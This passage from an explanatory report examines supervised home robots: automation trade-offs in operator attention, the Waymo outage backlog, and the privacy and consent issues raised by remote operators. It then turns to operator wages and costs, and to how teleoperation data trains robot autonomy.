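The trade-off was stronger in six experiments that moved from automation that analyzes information to automation that selects an action. The average correlation in these experiments was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed, though only two of the six measured performance after a failure. The distinction matters for home robots because supervised autonomy normally includes choosing actions. A robot that only analyzed information might highlight the cups on a screen and let the resident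 pick one.

In the experiment closest to home robotics, Li, Wickens and colleagues used a simulated robotic arm to compare stages of automation in routine and unusual situations. Of all the studies in the meta-analysis, theirs had the largest improvement in routine performance, the largest drop in workload and the largest loss of awareness. An operator could easily prefer such a system while becoming less prepared for it to fail.

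Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants, and only three used experts. None of the studies trained people by exposing them to a failure beforehand, so the meta-analysis can't show whether such training would have helped.

### A challenge from nuclear control rooms

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that these results apply to experienced people doing complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they questioned whether the existing data were suitable for designing automation for such work. They then tested the predictions in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, where licensed crews carried out procedures by hand and with three degrees of computer support. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they reported that awareness rose with more automation. They found neither the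 expected change in workload nor worse performance after a failure.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment wasn't a proper test. The failures were stuck valves in the plant, while the computer support kept working. The study measured awareness by asking operators which readings were important, but someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study also didn't measure routine performance, and with only eight crews it could easily have missed a real difference. The operators' own ratings of how well they stayed involved did fit the lumberjack effect.

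The dispute is partly about two kinds of failure, both of which happen in homes. If a drawer jams while the robot's software is working normally, the resident is in a similar position to the nuclear crews, and good automation may free up attention for the problem. If the software mistakes a metal bowl for a plastic one, the automation itself has failed, which is the case the meta-analysis covers.

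Aviation provides some evidence that experienced people also lose track of automated systems outside the laboratory. Of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents that Valerie Gawron documented in 2019, 58% involved poor awareness of the situation. But this list contains only flights on which something went wrong, so it can't show how often crews handled a failure well.

The size of the trade-off in skilled work is therefore still uncertain. A resident supervising alone is unlikely to have the nuclear crews' advantages, which included a license, colleagues in the same room and no competing task. Until someone tests residents directly, a manufacturer would be unwise to assume that they will respond as well as those crews did.

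### Recent experiments with robot operators

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) examined when people step in. Twenty-seven participants watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels and could help it once per tunnel by giving it a destination. The robot always got stuck eventually, for example in a narrow passage, and the researchers compared the time of each intervention with the moment when the robot had been stuck for 10 seconds.

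The 11 participants with moderate experience and the 5 with substantial experience gave the robot longer to solve the problem by itself than the 11 novices did. The tunnel the robot was in had a larger effect on when people stepped in than their experience did, so a company can't assume that an operator who responds well in one situation will do so in another.

Waiting, as the experienced participants did, would avoid unnecessary interventions when a robot is stuck behind a chair, but stopping it early, as a novice might, would be safer when it is moving a pan toward a child. An operator therefore needs to know both how often the robot recovers by itself and how much harm waiting could do. Jiang and colleagues argue that people should be able to step in on their own initiative and that robots should also ask for help. Because the robot failed in every tunnel, the experiment couldn't test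 how people respond after hours without trouble.

Trust can be too low as well as too high. Users of Assistron, the joystick-guided robot model described earlier, trusted it less than direct teleoperation even though it worked almost as well. Someone who distrusts a capable robot will interrupt it often and get less benefit from it.

How operators control a robot's movement and camera affects their workload. In *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence* (2026), participants operated a robot through a headset. Their average workload score was lowest, at 3.76, when they drove with a joystick and aimed the camera by moving their heads. It was highest, at 4.61, when they walked on a treadmill and aimed the camera with a joystick. Workload was higher in the first block of trials than in the third and fourth, so a short trial can make an interface seem more tiring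 than it is after practice.

Showing the operator a digital model of the robot can also help. Participants in *RoboTwin* (2025) traced a spiral with a robot arm and reported a lower workload with such a model than with video, whether the delay was almost zero or 100 milliseconds. But a model shows only what the sensors have detected, so if they miss a toddler, the operator could see a clear picture of an empty floor.

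Sharing control with software doesn't always reduce the operator's workload. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) predicted that it would for people driving a simulated robot along a forest path with a one-second delay, but shared control and switching control had similar outcomes.

Low workload doesn't prove good supervision, because someone who has stopped paying attention to a robot may also report very little effort. In *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators* (2026), people in Bristol controlled a robot arm in Genoa with a joystick or a touchscreen, or started a recorded movement with one click and supervised it. The researchers included the one-click mode only as a lower limit on mental effort, because it works only for tasks that are fully known and don't change.

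Headsets can also make operators ill. *The Role of Embodiment in Intuitive Whole-Body Teleoperation for Mobile Manipulation* (2025) found that sickness approached a concerning level when people controlled a real mobile manipulator but was minimal in simulation. The simulation sessions were shorter, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers expected shorter video delays and higher resolution to help. *Unwinding Rotations Reduces VR Sickness in Nonsimulated Immersive Telepresence* (2025) tested another remedy with a real robot, removing rotations from the operator's view. A nauseated operator may have a good view of a hazard but little attention to spare for it, so companies need to limit time in a headset as well as the number of robots each operator supervises.

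These experiments mostly took place in simulators and laboratories. *SAPS* (2026) included one person controlling a robot arm in their own home, but its main study had 14 able-bodied participants in an office. Kunz's workload ratings also come from a home, but he knew researchers were testing the robot and was using it for short tasks. In a test closer to ordinary supervision, a robot would work without trouble for several hours while the resident cooked or watched television. Researchers would then introduce a harmless mistake and measure how long the resident took to notice and correct it.

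### When the supervisor is busy

Even an alert and skilled person can be unavailable. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) tested a way to share failure recovery between two people. Twenty participants worked in pairs, one near a nursing-assistant robot and the other operating it remotely. Each had a main task, which they paused when the system assigned them a robot failure. Assigning failures adaptively shortened the total time and distributed the recovery work between the two. In a home, a caregiver could pick up a dropped spoon while a remote worker dealt with a software error, provided the system could track whether the caregiver was there and free to help.

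If there is only one operator, the obvious remedy is to give that person fewer robots. How many is too many depends on the task. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how often single robots needed help while learning four tasks, and used the results to estimate the load on an operator with ten robots:

operator's share of time busy = N · T_int / T_auto

Here N is the number of robots, T_int is the total intervention time for one robot, and T_auto is the time it spent running. In a task that involved handling a test tube, a robot needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds. With ten such robots, the operator would be busy about 31% of the time. For the easiest of the four tasks, it would be 8.5%.

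As with fan-out, these averages don't show how often requests coincide. Too little work is also a problem, since an operator who is busy 8.5% of the time has nothing to do for the rest, and fewer robots would make the work even more monotonous. Giving each operator fewer robots is therefore a good remedy for overload only if the robots can alert the operator when they need help. If the operator has to spot problems by watching, the half-hour limit on attention still applies.

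### The San Francisco power cut

Requests for help can overwhelm remote staff even when the software can handle most situations by itself, as Waymo found in December 2025. On December 20, a power cut left traffic lights dark across San Francisco and affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Several of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

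Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) explains that Waymo has a team that answers questions from its cars in particular situations. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm the choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections on the day of the San Francisco outage, but many requests came within a short time. The resulting backlog delayed some responses and added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

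A small increase over capacity can cause long waits. Suppose ten workers can together answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 12. If an outage triples the requests to 36, the backlog grows by 16 every minute. After 15 minutes, 240 requests are waiting and a new one takes 12 minutes to reach the front. These figures are illustrative because Waymo didn't disclose how many requests it received or how long the cars waited.

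The delays can also make one another worse. A commentary published by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might then need to free a particular car first, which is difficult if the system handles each vehicle as a separate case. If they answer requests in the order they arrive, the car blocking the others could be at the back of the queue.

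Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. The distinction is useful but incomplete, because the software's rule for requesting confirmation created the demand on human staff. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was smaller, but even sensible requests could add to a dangerous delay.

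As the outage continued and officials urged people to stay off the roads, Waymo paused its service in the area, directed the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. Afterward it began giving the cars more information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively, and it promised to improve its emergency procedures. The software change reduces the load on staff by leaving more decisions to the cars, which helps only if the cars usually make the right choice without confirmation. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told Insurance Journal that the episode showed a need to regulate how companies use remote operation.

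### What carries over to homes

A faulty software update could cause a similar surge among home robots. Requests can also coincide without a fault, because many households clear the table at about the same time in the evening. A company that staffs for the daily average would have too few operators when people most want help.

A power cut would often shut down a home's router, so a robot running on its battery couldn't ask for help. Remote staff would lose contact with many homes at once, and requests for help might surge when the power returned and all the robots reconnected. To spread out the load, the company could have robots with no urgent problem wait a random time before asking for help.

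Unlike a vehicle stuck in a traffic jam, a robot that stops in one apartment doesn't block a robot in another or delay an ambulance. Most home robots can stand still for hours without harming anyone, and a resident may be able to move an obstacle or finish the chore. But residents who depend on the robot for water or medication may be the least able to do either.

These delays are tolerable if the robot has a safe waiting state, which is one it can stay in without help for as long as necessary. A robot carrying soup could put the pan down on a stable surface out of a child's reach before calling for help. Designers need to compare how long each state remains safe with the longest plausible wait for an operator. A state that is safe for two minutes isn't good enough if operators respond in 30 seconds on average but sometimes take 12 minutes.

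This comparison should take place before the task begins. When operators are busy, a robot could continue folding towels but postpone feeding someone, because it can safely stop partway through folding but not while a person has food in their mouth. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, and reliable automatic responses to failures that develop within seconds. She wrote that if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, the process should not be built. A manufacturer could apply that rule to a single function and leave that function out of an otherwise useful robot.

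## Remote operators in the home: privacy, consent and security

A company that relies on remote workers to help its home robots needs access to parts of its customers' lives that most strangers never see. A worker who keeps a robot's pan of soup away from a toddler has to see the toddler, and will probably also see the pill bottles by the sink and the bank letter on the table.

### What an operator can see, hear and do

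NEO's two cameras have very wide fisheye lenses, and its four microphones can focus on sound from one direction, according to 1X's *NEO*. During a remote session, the operator sees and hears through these cameras and microphones, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*.

A security camera stays where its owner puts it and can't look behind a closed door, but a robot's operator can send the robot into the bedroom, open a drawer and turn over a letter to read the other side. A visiting cleaner can do this too, but residents know who the cleaner is, can see which room the cleaner is in, and don't normally expect the cleaner to film the visit. Residents can't see who is watching through a robot, or whether a colleague is looking at the same screen.

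The operator may also be a member of the household. 1X advertises that owners can control NEO from anywhere in the world with a phone app and a headset. A man could use this to check whether he left the oven on, but he could also use it to monitor his wife. Rules that cover only the company's employees would not restrict this use.

### Expert Mode

NEO's owners can book remote operators, whom 1X calls Experts. By June 2026, 1X's product page, *NEO*, described the robot as autonomous by default. The page describes the Expert as both guiding and remotely supervising the robot. Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025) describes the role more directly, as a US-based employee in a headset controlling the robot.

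Owners choose when operators work and can list the harder tasks they want them to do, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. Unpublished and BGR describe most of the other protections.

| Protection | What it is supposed to do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Limits sessions to times the owner has chosen | Who else will be home by then |
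| Owner approval | Prevents an Expert from taking control without permission | Whether anyone else in the home has a say |
| No-go zones | Keep an Expert from sending the robot into certain areas | What the cameras can see through an open door |
| Blurring | Hides people from the Expert | Whether stored recordings are blurred too |
| Ear rings that change color | Show that an Expert is active | Whether a visitor knows what the color means |
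| Opting out | Limits some data collection and sharing | Which data the company still needs for a session |

1X's pages confirm the scheduling. They also mention the ear rings, but describe them as lights that show NEO's status, such as battery level and attention, so a visitor could easily mistake a warning about an operator for a low battery. The claims about approval, no-go zones and blurring come from press reports at the launch, and Road to VR described blurring only as a possibility.

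In late October 2026, the Russian magazine Компьютерра reported that NEO was already on sale but that an operator in a headset controlled it. In May, 1X had planned the first deliveries to private customers for the end of the year, according to heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*, and in November Koetsier still described the robot as upcoming. Customers had therefore not yet been able to test most of the promised protections.

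### What happens to the recordings

1X wants recordings from homes to improve its software. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told The Wall Street Journal, "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better," as Unpublished reports. He called this a social contract that buyers accept. Road to VR reports that he described privacy as a sliding scale, with NEO working better the more data an owner shares.

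Early customers agreed to documents that explain little of this. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) require buyers to confirm that they have read and consent to the company's privacy policy. But the *Privacy Policy* (2025), last updated the day before the launch, mainly covers contact details, payments and activity on the website. It doesn't mention video or audio from the robot, or Expert sessions. The Terms of Sale, which buyers see only when 1X invites them to complete the purchase, may go into more detail.

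Under the policy's general rules, 1X may disclose personal information to the police when it believes in good faith that this is necessary or appropriate. It may also transfer the information in a sale or bankruptcy, and it sets no fixed limit on how long it keeps it. If these rules also apply to recordings, 1X could give the police video of someone's kitchen, and another company could still hold that video after 1X has closed.

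Other manufacturers are more specific. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, written for the company's four-legged robot, says that the performance data the robot sends does not include images or audio. Customers have to take a separate step to share images or audio.

The choice to opt out matters most before the first session. An owner who opts out later can ask a company to delete a recording, but deletion doesn't undo any model training already done with it.

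### When blurring hides the hazard

A privacy filter can hide something the operator needs to avoid. Suppose the filter replaces each 5-centimeter square of the scene with a single color. A face is then about three squares wide, which is usually too coarse to recognize. But a child's fingers on the edge of a drawer are each much narrower than one square, so the operator may not notice them before closing the drawer.

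Daniel Butler, Maya Cakmak and colleagues examined this conflict in *The Privacy-Utility Tradeoff for Remotely Teleoperated Robots* (2015). They surveyed people's attitudes to privacy, then tested how well operators could do a task when filters altered what they saw. Respondents wanted protection from operators and preferred some filters to others. For that task, the researchers found a filter that balanced privacy with the operator's need to see.

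How much an operator needs to see depends on the task. An operator may be able to put a box on a shelf without seeing anyone's face, but can't safely feed someone without watching their mouth.

A digital model like the one tested in *RoboTwin*, a newer experiment, could replace video altogether and leave out faces and letters, though the experiment wasn't about privacy.

Companies that sell security cameras already face a choice between privacy and detail. Axis offers two methods of hiding people in video. One hides everything that moves against a fixed background and is meant for indoor scenes where privacy matters most. In Axis's demonstration, it hides the swings in a playground as well as the children. This method would hardly work on a robot, because almost the whole picture changes when the camera moves. The other method uses AI to find people and hides only them, which keeps more detail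 but can miss someone.

EarthRovers, outdoor robots that people drive over the internet, blur faces automatically. The blurring works best when a face is within about 2 meters of the camera, and many people in a living room would be farther away. Its developers still call the feature a work in progress.

Even rare filter failures matter, because one clear frame can be enough to identify someone. At 90 frames a second, each of NEO's cameras produces 324,000 frames in an hour. If a person's face is in view the whole time and the filter hides it in 99.9% of the frames, the face is still visible in 324 of them.

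A designer can reduce the conflict between privacy and safety by blurring the operator's video but not the safety layer's. Suprema's *Configure Privacy & Overlay Settings*, a guide for security cameras, describes a blur that applies only to the display, while the AI analyzes the original video. A robot built this way could detect a child whom the operator sees only as a blur. But the original video would still exist, at least briefly, and anyone who gained access to it could see the child.

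Requiring the owner's approval can also conflict with safety. Suppose a robot stalls with its arm pressing someone against a counter, and the owner doesn't answer the phone. If the company has promised to wait for the owner's approval, its operator can't take over without breaking that promise. The company could let anyone in the home grant emergency access with a button or a spoken command, although the person who needs help may be unable to use either.

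### People who did not choose the robot

The buyer can agree to the cameras, but they also film everyone else in the home. *NEO Home Robot*, 1X's launch announcement (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), listed opening doors for guests among the things NEO would do from the first day. The robot would then be filming guests before their host could ask whether they minded.

A notice on the robot could help. Cognite's *Humanoid Robot Demonstration Privacy Notice* describes a humanoid with a highly visible QR code that leads to a list of what its sensors may capture, including video, sound and heat signatures. That may be enough at a trade show, but in a home, a guest would have to walk up to the cameras to scan the code, and young children couldn't read the notice.

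Telling guests about a camera also does not mean they have agreed to it. A host can switch the robot off for a dinner party if a guest objects, but this is much harder if a resident needs the robot's help to drink. The guest may then have to choose between being filmed and staying away.

Parents normally decide for young children, but a teenager may have good reasons to keep an operator out of the bedroom. If only the owner's app controls the no-go zones, the teenager depends on a parent to set one. A home care worker could lose their job for refusing to work in front of the robot. The family may want the recordings to make sure the worker treats their mother well, but the worker may reasonably fear that the family will also use them to count every break.

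Some residents can't give meaningful consent. Brian Marquis, who has dementia, can tell a robot called Robbie whether he wants to exercise. If a company added remote operators to such a robot, Marquis saying yes to an exercise video wouldn't show that he had agreed to let a stranger watch him.

Permission can also depend on who controls the building. Sean Donovan, an Airbnb host in San Francisco, has accused The Bot Company, a home robot startup led by Kyle Vogt, of testing a robot in his house without telling him. He filed a lawsuit on May 26, 2026, according to Ars Technica (2026). He said he went to take care of the trash during the guests' stay and saw bundles of wires and a six-foot machine that resembled a Roomba with treads.

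The Next Web's *Kyle Vogt’s Bot Company is being sued* (2026) reports that Donovan alleges more than 30 workers came to the house in shifts. He wants $12,383.50 for damage and lost income. Other hosts have made similar complaints, according to Tom's Hardware's *A robot startup is wreaking havoc on short-term rentals in San Francisco*. Early coverage included no response from the company and no ruling.

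He objects less to the robot than to the alleged deception. Digital Citizen's *Robot startup accused of secretly testing machines inside San Francisco Airbnb rentals* reports that he would have been willing to discuss a commercial arrangement if the company had been honest. An honest request would also have let him put away family heirlooms and private papers.

### Leaks and break-ins

Images can leak without anyone breaking into a robot. In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that intimate pictures from test versions of iRobot's Roomba had appeared in online groups. One showed a woman on the toilet. iRobot had sent the images to Scale AI, whose contract workers labeled the objects in them to train software. Some of these workers had shared the images. iRobot said the robots were development models that it never sold, and that the people testing them had agreed to the recording.

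Those people may have known that a robot was filming them without expecting someone in another country to label the pictures. A home robot's recordings can also reach people other than its operator, including those who label data, fix software or investigate complaints. Blurring the operator's screen does not protect a resident's privacy from these people unless the company also blurs the stored copy.

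Outsiders have also gained access to robots. Fortune reported that one man accidentally accessed thousands of robot vacuums. In September 2025, IEEE Spectrum described a flaw that security researchers had found in several robots from the Chinese company Unitree, including humanoids. The flaw could let someone nearby take complete control of a robot, and the attack could then spread to other robots within range.

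A flaw in shared software can expose every home that has the same robot. The harm also depends on what the robot can do. An intruder who takes over a vacuum cleaner with a camera can watch and listen, while one who takes over a mobile manipulator might also turn on a stove or unlock a door.

The safety layer might not prevent this. It can stop an arm from hitting someone, but opening a front door slowly and gently may not trigger any limit. A manufacturer could require someone in the home to confirm such actions, and add a physical switch that cuts off the cameras and remote control. The robot could also log every connection and let the resident read the log, which would help detect misuse by employees as well as intruders.

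### "We already let in cleaners"

Defenders of remote operation can point out that people already give cleaners their house keys and let carers see them undressed. A remote operator can't pocket a ring, and the company can record everything the robot does. Some people may also find it less embarrassing to be seen by an operator in another city than by a neighbor.

According to The Robot Report, Vogt cited Airbnb and Uber, which raised privacy concerns from the start but became popular anyway because they were convenient, cheap and new. He suggested that people sometimes accept such trade-offs more readily than expected.

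A small poll gives him some support. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* asked the site's WhatsApp followers about a robot that learns from data in their home. Of 870 respondents, 340 (39%) called this awful and a total breach of privacy, and 48 were simply happy with it. The largest group, 409 people, were unsure about the data but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot. The respondents chose to take part, so these shares may not hold for the general public.

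Unlike a human cleaner, who soon forgets most of what was on the kitchen table, Tau Robotics keeps the video from its cleanings indefinitely unless a customer asks the company to delete it. Its terms also give it a perpetual, worldwide license to use the footage, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*.

It also leaves out how many people may be involved. Suppose a company has 200 operators and assigns one at random to each of a household's 50 weekly sessions. The expected number of different people who see inside the home in a year is

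200 · (1 − (199/200)⁵⁰) ≈ 44

A household with a regular cleaner lets in one person, whose name it knows. It can ask the cleaner's other customers about them and decide not to invite them back.

All of these differences are avoidable. A company could give each household three named operators, let residents reject one, and delete recordings after a month unless the household agrees to keep them longer. The comparison with a cleaner would then be much fairer, but the company would have less training data and less freedom to assign whichever operator was available.

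Better software could also reduce how often a stranger watches the home. According to a commentary on Robohub, concerns about remote work are likely to fade as robots need less human help, but privacy risks are inherent in the technology. An autonomous robot still needs its cameras, and its manufacturer can keep the recordings even if no operator ever connects.

### Who the operators are

1X's operators work at the company's headquarters in California, according to BGR, but other companies are looking for cheaper locations. In June 2026 Gatsby, another San Francisco cleaning service, used an operator in Mexico to clean a home in the United States, according to the Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job*. Encord, which records training data for robot companies, planned a center for remote operators in Hayward, California. Its co-founder Ulrik Hansen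 said that once operators had learned where robots fail, the company could move the work abroad or to the Midwest.

Job listings give some idea of what robot operators earn in the United States. Physical Intelligence, which develops AI models for robots, offered $25 an hour plus benefits, with shifts that included midnight to 8 a.m. Another listing, on ev.careers, offered $26 to $30 an hour for operating a humanoid. These jobs may involve collecting training data rather than helping customers at home.

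Moving the work abroad could save companies a lot of money. DigiconAsia reports that workers in the Philippines supervise robots in Japanese convenience stores for a few hundred dollars a month. A wage of $400 for a full-time month of about 173 hours would be $2.31 an hour, less than a tenth of what Physical Intelligence offered.

The work can be tiring even when it looks easy. Fernando Flores, who operates robot arms for Encord, can spend eight hours a day making them pour the same cup of coffee. He told the newspaper that the repetition can cause discomfort and that people underestimate how much thought the job requires. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, based on visits to a robotics laboratory, argues that demonstrations of autonomous machines hide the skilled human work behind them. Hiding that work in a home would also keep residents from knowing when a person is operating the robot.

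Much less is public about how companies vet operators. The ev.careers listing includes a clean driving record among its qualifications, but that is weak evidence that someone will respect a customer's privacy at home. Neither 1X's privacy policy nor its pre-order terms explain how the company screens its Experts. A customer could reasonably ask whether operators undergo a criminal background check, whether they can take a phone into the control room, and which country's courts could hear a complaint.

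Companies also have to prepare operators for what they may see. If an operator in Mexico sees a resident lying on the floor in San Francisco, calling the local emergency number would reach Mexican emergency services. Before the session begins, the operator needs the resident's address and a way to reach American emergency services.

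## Do simple teleoperated robots become autonomous? The argument and its premises

Stretch drives itself more than it used to, and some people expect simple, human-controlled robots in general to go the same way. Their argument has five premises:

1. A simple robot leaves perception and judgment to a person.
2. Human attention is slow and costly.
3. Onboard software is the cheapest way to fix many of the resulting problems.
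4. Teleoperation produces the data that trains such software.
5. Users and manufacturers accept the change.

If all five premises are true, a manufacturer has good reason to automate one function after another. But only the first premise is about simplicity, and the other four would apply equally well to a complicated humanoid steered by someone wearing a headset.

The first premise is also ambiguous. If "simple" describes the robot's body, the Roomba is a counterexample. If it means leaving decisions to a person, the premise is true by definition, but the conclusion becomes much less interesting. A robot that decides nothing can't become less autonomous, so any change in who decides makes it more autonomous. A more interesting claim would be that simple robots gain autonomy faster than others, or that they gain it even when their makers want to keep a person in control.

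### What an hour of attention costs

Physical Intelligence offered robot operators in the United States $25 an hour, and the low Philippine wage estimated earlier was $2.31 an hour. Dividing each wage by the number of robots an operator looks after (the fan-out) gives the labor cost per robot per hour.

| Robots per operator | At $25 an hour | At $2.31 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25.00 | $2.31 |
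| 2 | $12.50 | $1.16 |
| 10 | $2.50 | $0.23 |

These figures leave out benefits and idle time. If operators are busy for only 60% of a shift, an hour of direct teleoperation costs $41.67 at the American wage.

Tau's cleaning service charges about $30 an hour for each robot, and each robot costs $50,000 to make. If a robot works 2,000 hours a year for three years, that cost comes to $8.33 an hour. With one operator per robot at $25 an hour, Tau would lose $3.33 an hour before paying for transport or repairs. With two robots per operator, it would have $9.17 an hour per robot left to cover those expenses.

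The incentive to automate weakens as the robots improve. Going from one robot per operator to two saves $12.50 per robot-hour at the American wage, and going from two to ten saves another $10. Removing the operator saves only the last $2.50. Moving the work to the Philippines reduces the cost to $2.31 per robot-hour without better software, so a company could hire abroad instead of making its robots more autonomous.

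When residents steer the robot themselves, nobody pays an operator, but simple tasks can take a long time, as they did for Henry Evans and Keith Platt.

### Teleoperation as a lasting business

Haoru Xue, who works on robot learning, expects companies to sell remote help while they develop better software. In *Teleoperation-as-a-Service (TaaS)* (2025), he imagines a supervisor watching three to five robots and taking over when, for example, one can't fit the biggest pot into the dishwasher. At $25 an hour, the supervisor would cost $5 to $8.33 per robot-hour. Xue calls the service a bridge and puts full autonomy five to ten years away.

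It could last longer than that, because good software makes human help cheaper. Suppose a laundry robot needs ten corrections per load, and each takes a specialist 30 seconds, including the time to connect. At $25 an hour, the corrections cost $2.08 per load. Software that halves the number of corrections saves about a dollar per load, which may not justify years of work on rare garments. The company might keep a small team of specialists indefinitely, as banks with good websites still keep call centers.

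Customers may also want a human operator for chores that no software can do yet. NEO's subscription costs $499 a month, which would buy about 20 hours of help a month, or 40 minutes a day, if all of it went to wages at $25 an hour. 1X could include occasional help for years, but not a full-time operator.

Remote help has drawbacks besides the operator's wage, including privacy risks and delays when many robots need help at once. A lasting service is most plausible for chores like laundry, where mistakes are harmless and corrections are short, but software also handles those chores best.

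### When software is the cheapest fix

Software is expensive to write but almost free to copy, so its cost per robot falls as the fleet grows. Suppose developing a reliable way to grasp cups costs $500,000. Across 10,000 NEOs, that is $50 per robot. Aaron Edsinger of Hello Robot expects to build only 200 to 300 Stretch 4s, according to *Is Silicon Valley ready to put robots in people’s homes?* Across 250 robots, the same software would cost $2,000 per robot.

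A small manufacturer of simple robots therefore has less reason to write such software than a large manufacturer of complicated ones. It can still use software that others have developed, as Hello Robot does.

Sometimes a physical fix is cheaper than a software one. A lid keeps tea in a cup, and a chin strap held Evans's sensor in place during spasms. Hello Robot fixed the early Stretch's awkward positioning partly with new wheels.

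Software can also make an operator's job easier without replacing them, as automatic mode switching does. Many small fixes like this could make direct teleoperation comfortable enough to reduce demand for autonomy.

### How demonstrations and corrections become training data

A demonstration is a recording of a person steering the robot. It contains the camera images, the joint positions and the person's commands. Training adjusts a model's internal settings until the movements it predicts from the images and positions resemble the person's.

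Imitation has two weaknesses. A small error can put the robot in a situation that no demonstration covers, where it makes a larger error. The robot also can't expect to become much better than the people it copies. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, a paper from Physical Intelligence, addressed both with a method called Recap. They began with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, then repeated the following steps for each new task:

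1. People demonstrate the task, and the model learns to imitate them. This step happens only once.
2. The robot tries the task by itself. A person records whether each attempt succeeded, and in some attempts an expert watches and takes over to correct mistakes.
3. A second model uses the recordings to learn to predict how much longer the task will take.
4. The researchers use these predictions to label the robot's movements as good or bad, then retrain the first model on all the recordings, including the failures.

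The labels depend on how much a movement speeds up the task compared with the prediction:

advantage = time left before − time spent − time left after

Suppose the second model predicts that folding a shirt will take another 60 seconds. The robot works for 5 seconds, and the prediction drops to 50. The advantage is 60 − 5 − 50 = 5 seconds, so the movement was better than expected. If the robot crumples the sleeve instead and the prediction rises to 75, the advantage is −20 seconds.

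The researchers label movements above a threshold as positive, along with all human corrections, assuming that experts correct well. After training, they prompt the model for "positive" movements. The failures are useful because the model learns from them what such movements don't look like.

Even expert corrections have limits. Amin and colleagues note that taking over disrupts the task, that experts are inconsistent, and that corrections can't improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself, and leave the fine-tuning to practice.

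### What practice achieved

With Recap, π∗0.6 more than doubled its number of successful tasks per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry. Failures fell by about half. The robot succeeded at least 90% of the time on every main task except the varied laundry, which the researchers measured with button-up shirts, one of the hardest garments. It made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

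Some of the improvement required no further teleoperation. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without human corrections raised the robot's output by about 50%. In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up from a starting position that often led to mistakes. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

People still had to judge the attempts and reset the scene, so their work changed but did not end. Most of the tests also used two arms fixed in place, so they provide little evidence about a robot that has to find the laundry first.

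Evidence from paying customers supports the premise more directly. *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) reports that interventions per load on Weave's laundry robots fell by 50%, and repeated missed grasps by 42%, when the company added Weave's own recordings to the model's initial training. Ultra, which packs warehouse orders, reported a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. People step in when its robots make mistakes, and recordings of these interventions help train the next model.

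In both businesses, human help produced data that reduced the need for it. But each business's robots repeated one narrow task all day. A home robot that waters plants on Monday and changes a pillowcase on Thursday would collect examples of each task much more slowly.

Since October 2026, other manufacturers have been able to run the same loop. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service that lets them upload recordings, train a model and run it over the internet. A company called Almond used it for four days to teach a two-armed robot to smooth the edges of small parts. Some early users had connection problems. A home robot that depended on such a service could lose its software and its remote operator in the same internet outage.

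### Learning with less steering

Newer models need fewer recordings of people operating the specific robot they control. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a general model that matches the separate versions of π∗0.6 trained for laundry, espresso and boxes. Its training data included recordings of robots controlled by those specialized models, so some of its demonstrations came from software.

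The researchers also asked π0.7 to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which they had collected no demonstrations. Given only the instruction, it completed part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. After several such sessions, the researchers used the spoken instructions to train the part of the system that chooses the next step, and the robot could then do the task without coaching.

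In another test, π0.7 folded laundry with two heavy industrial arms that had never appeared in its folding data. It succeeded about as often as expert teleoperators who had an average of 375 hours of teleoperation experience but were using those arms for the first time. A company with a new robot might therefore get useful autonomy without first teleoperating it for years.

Recordings of people doing chores with their own hands can also replace some teleoperation. In September 2026 the American company Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model on humanoids that tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels in 30 homes they had never entered. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a model that hadn't learned from Figure's recordings of human behavior. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*,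 a trial counted as a failure if a person intervened for safety, and partial success earned no credit.

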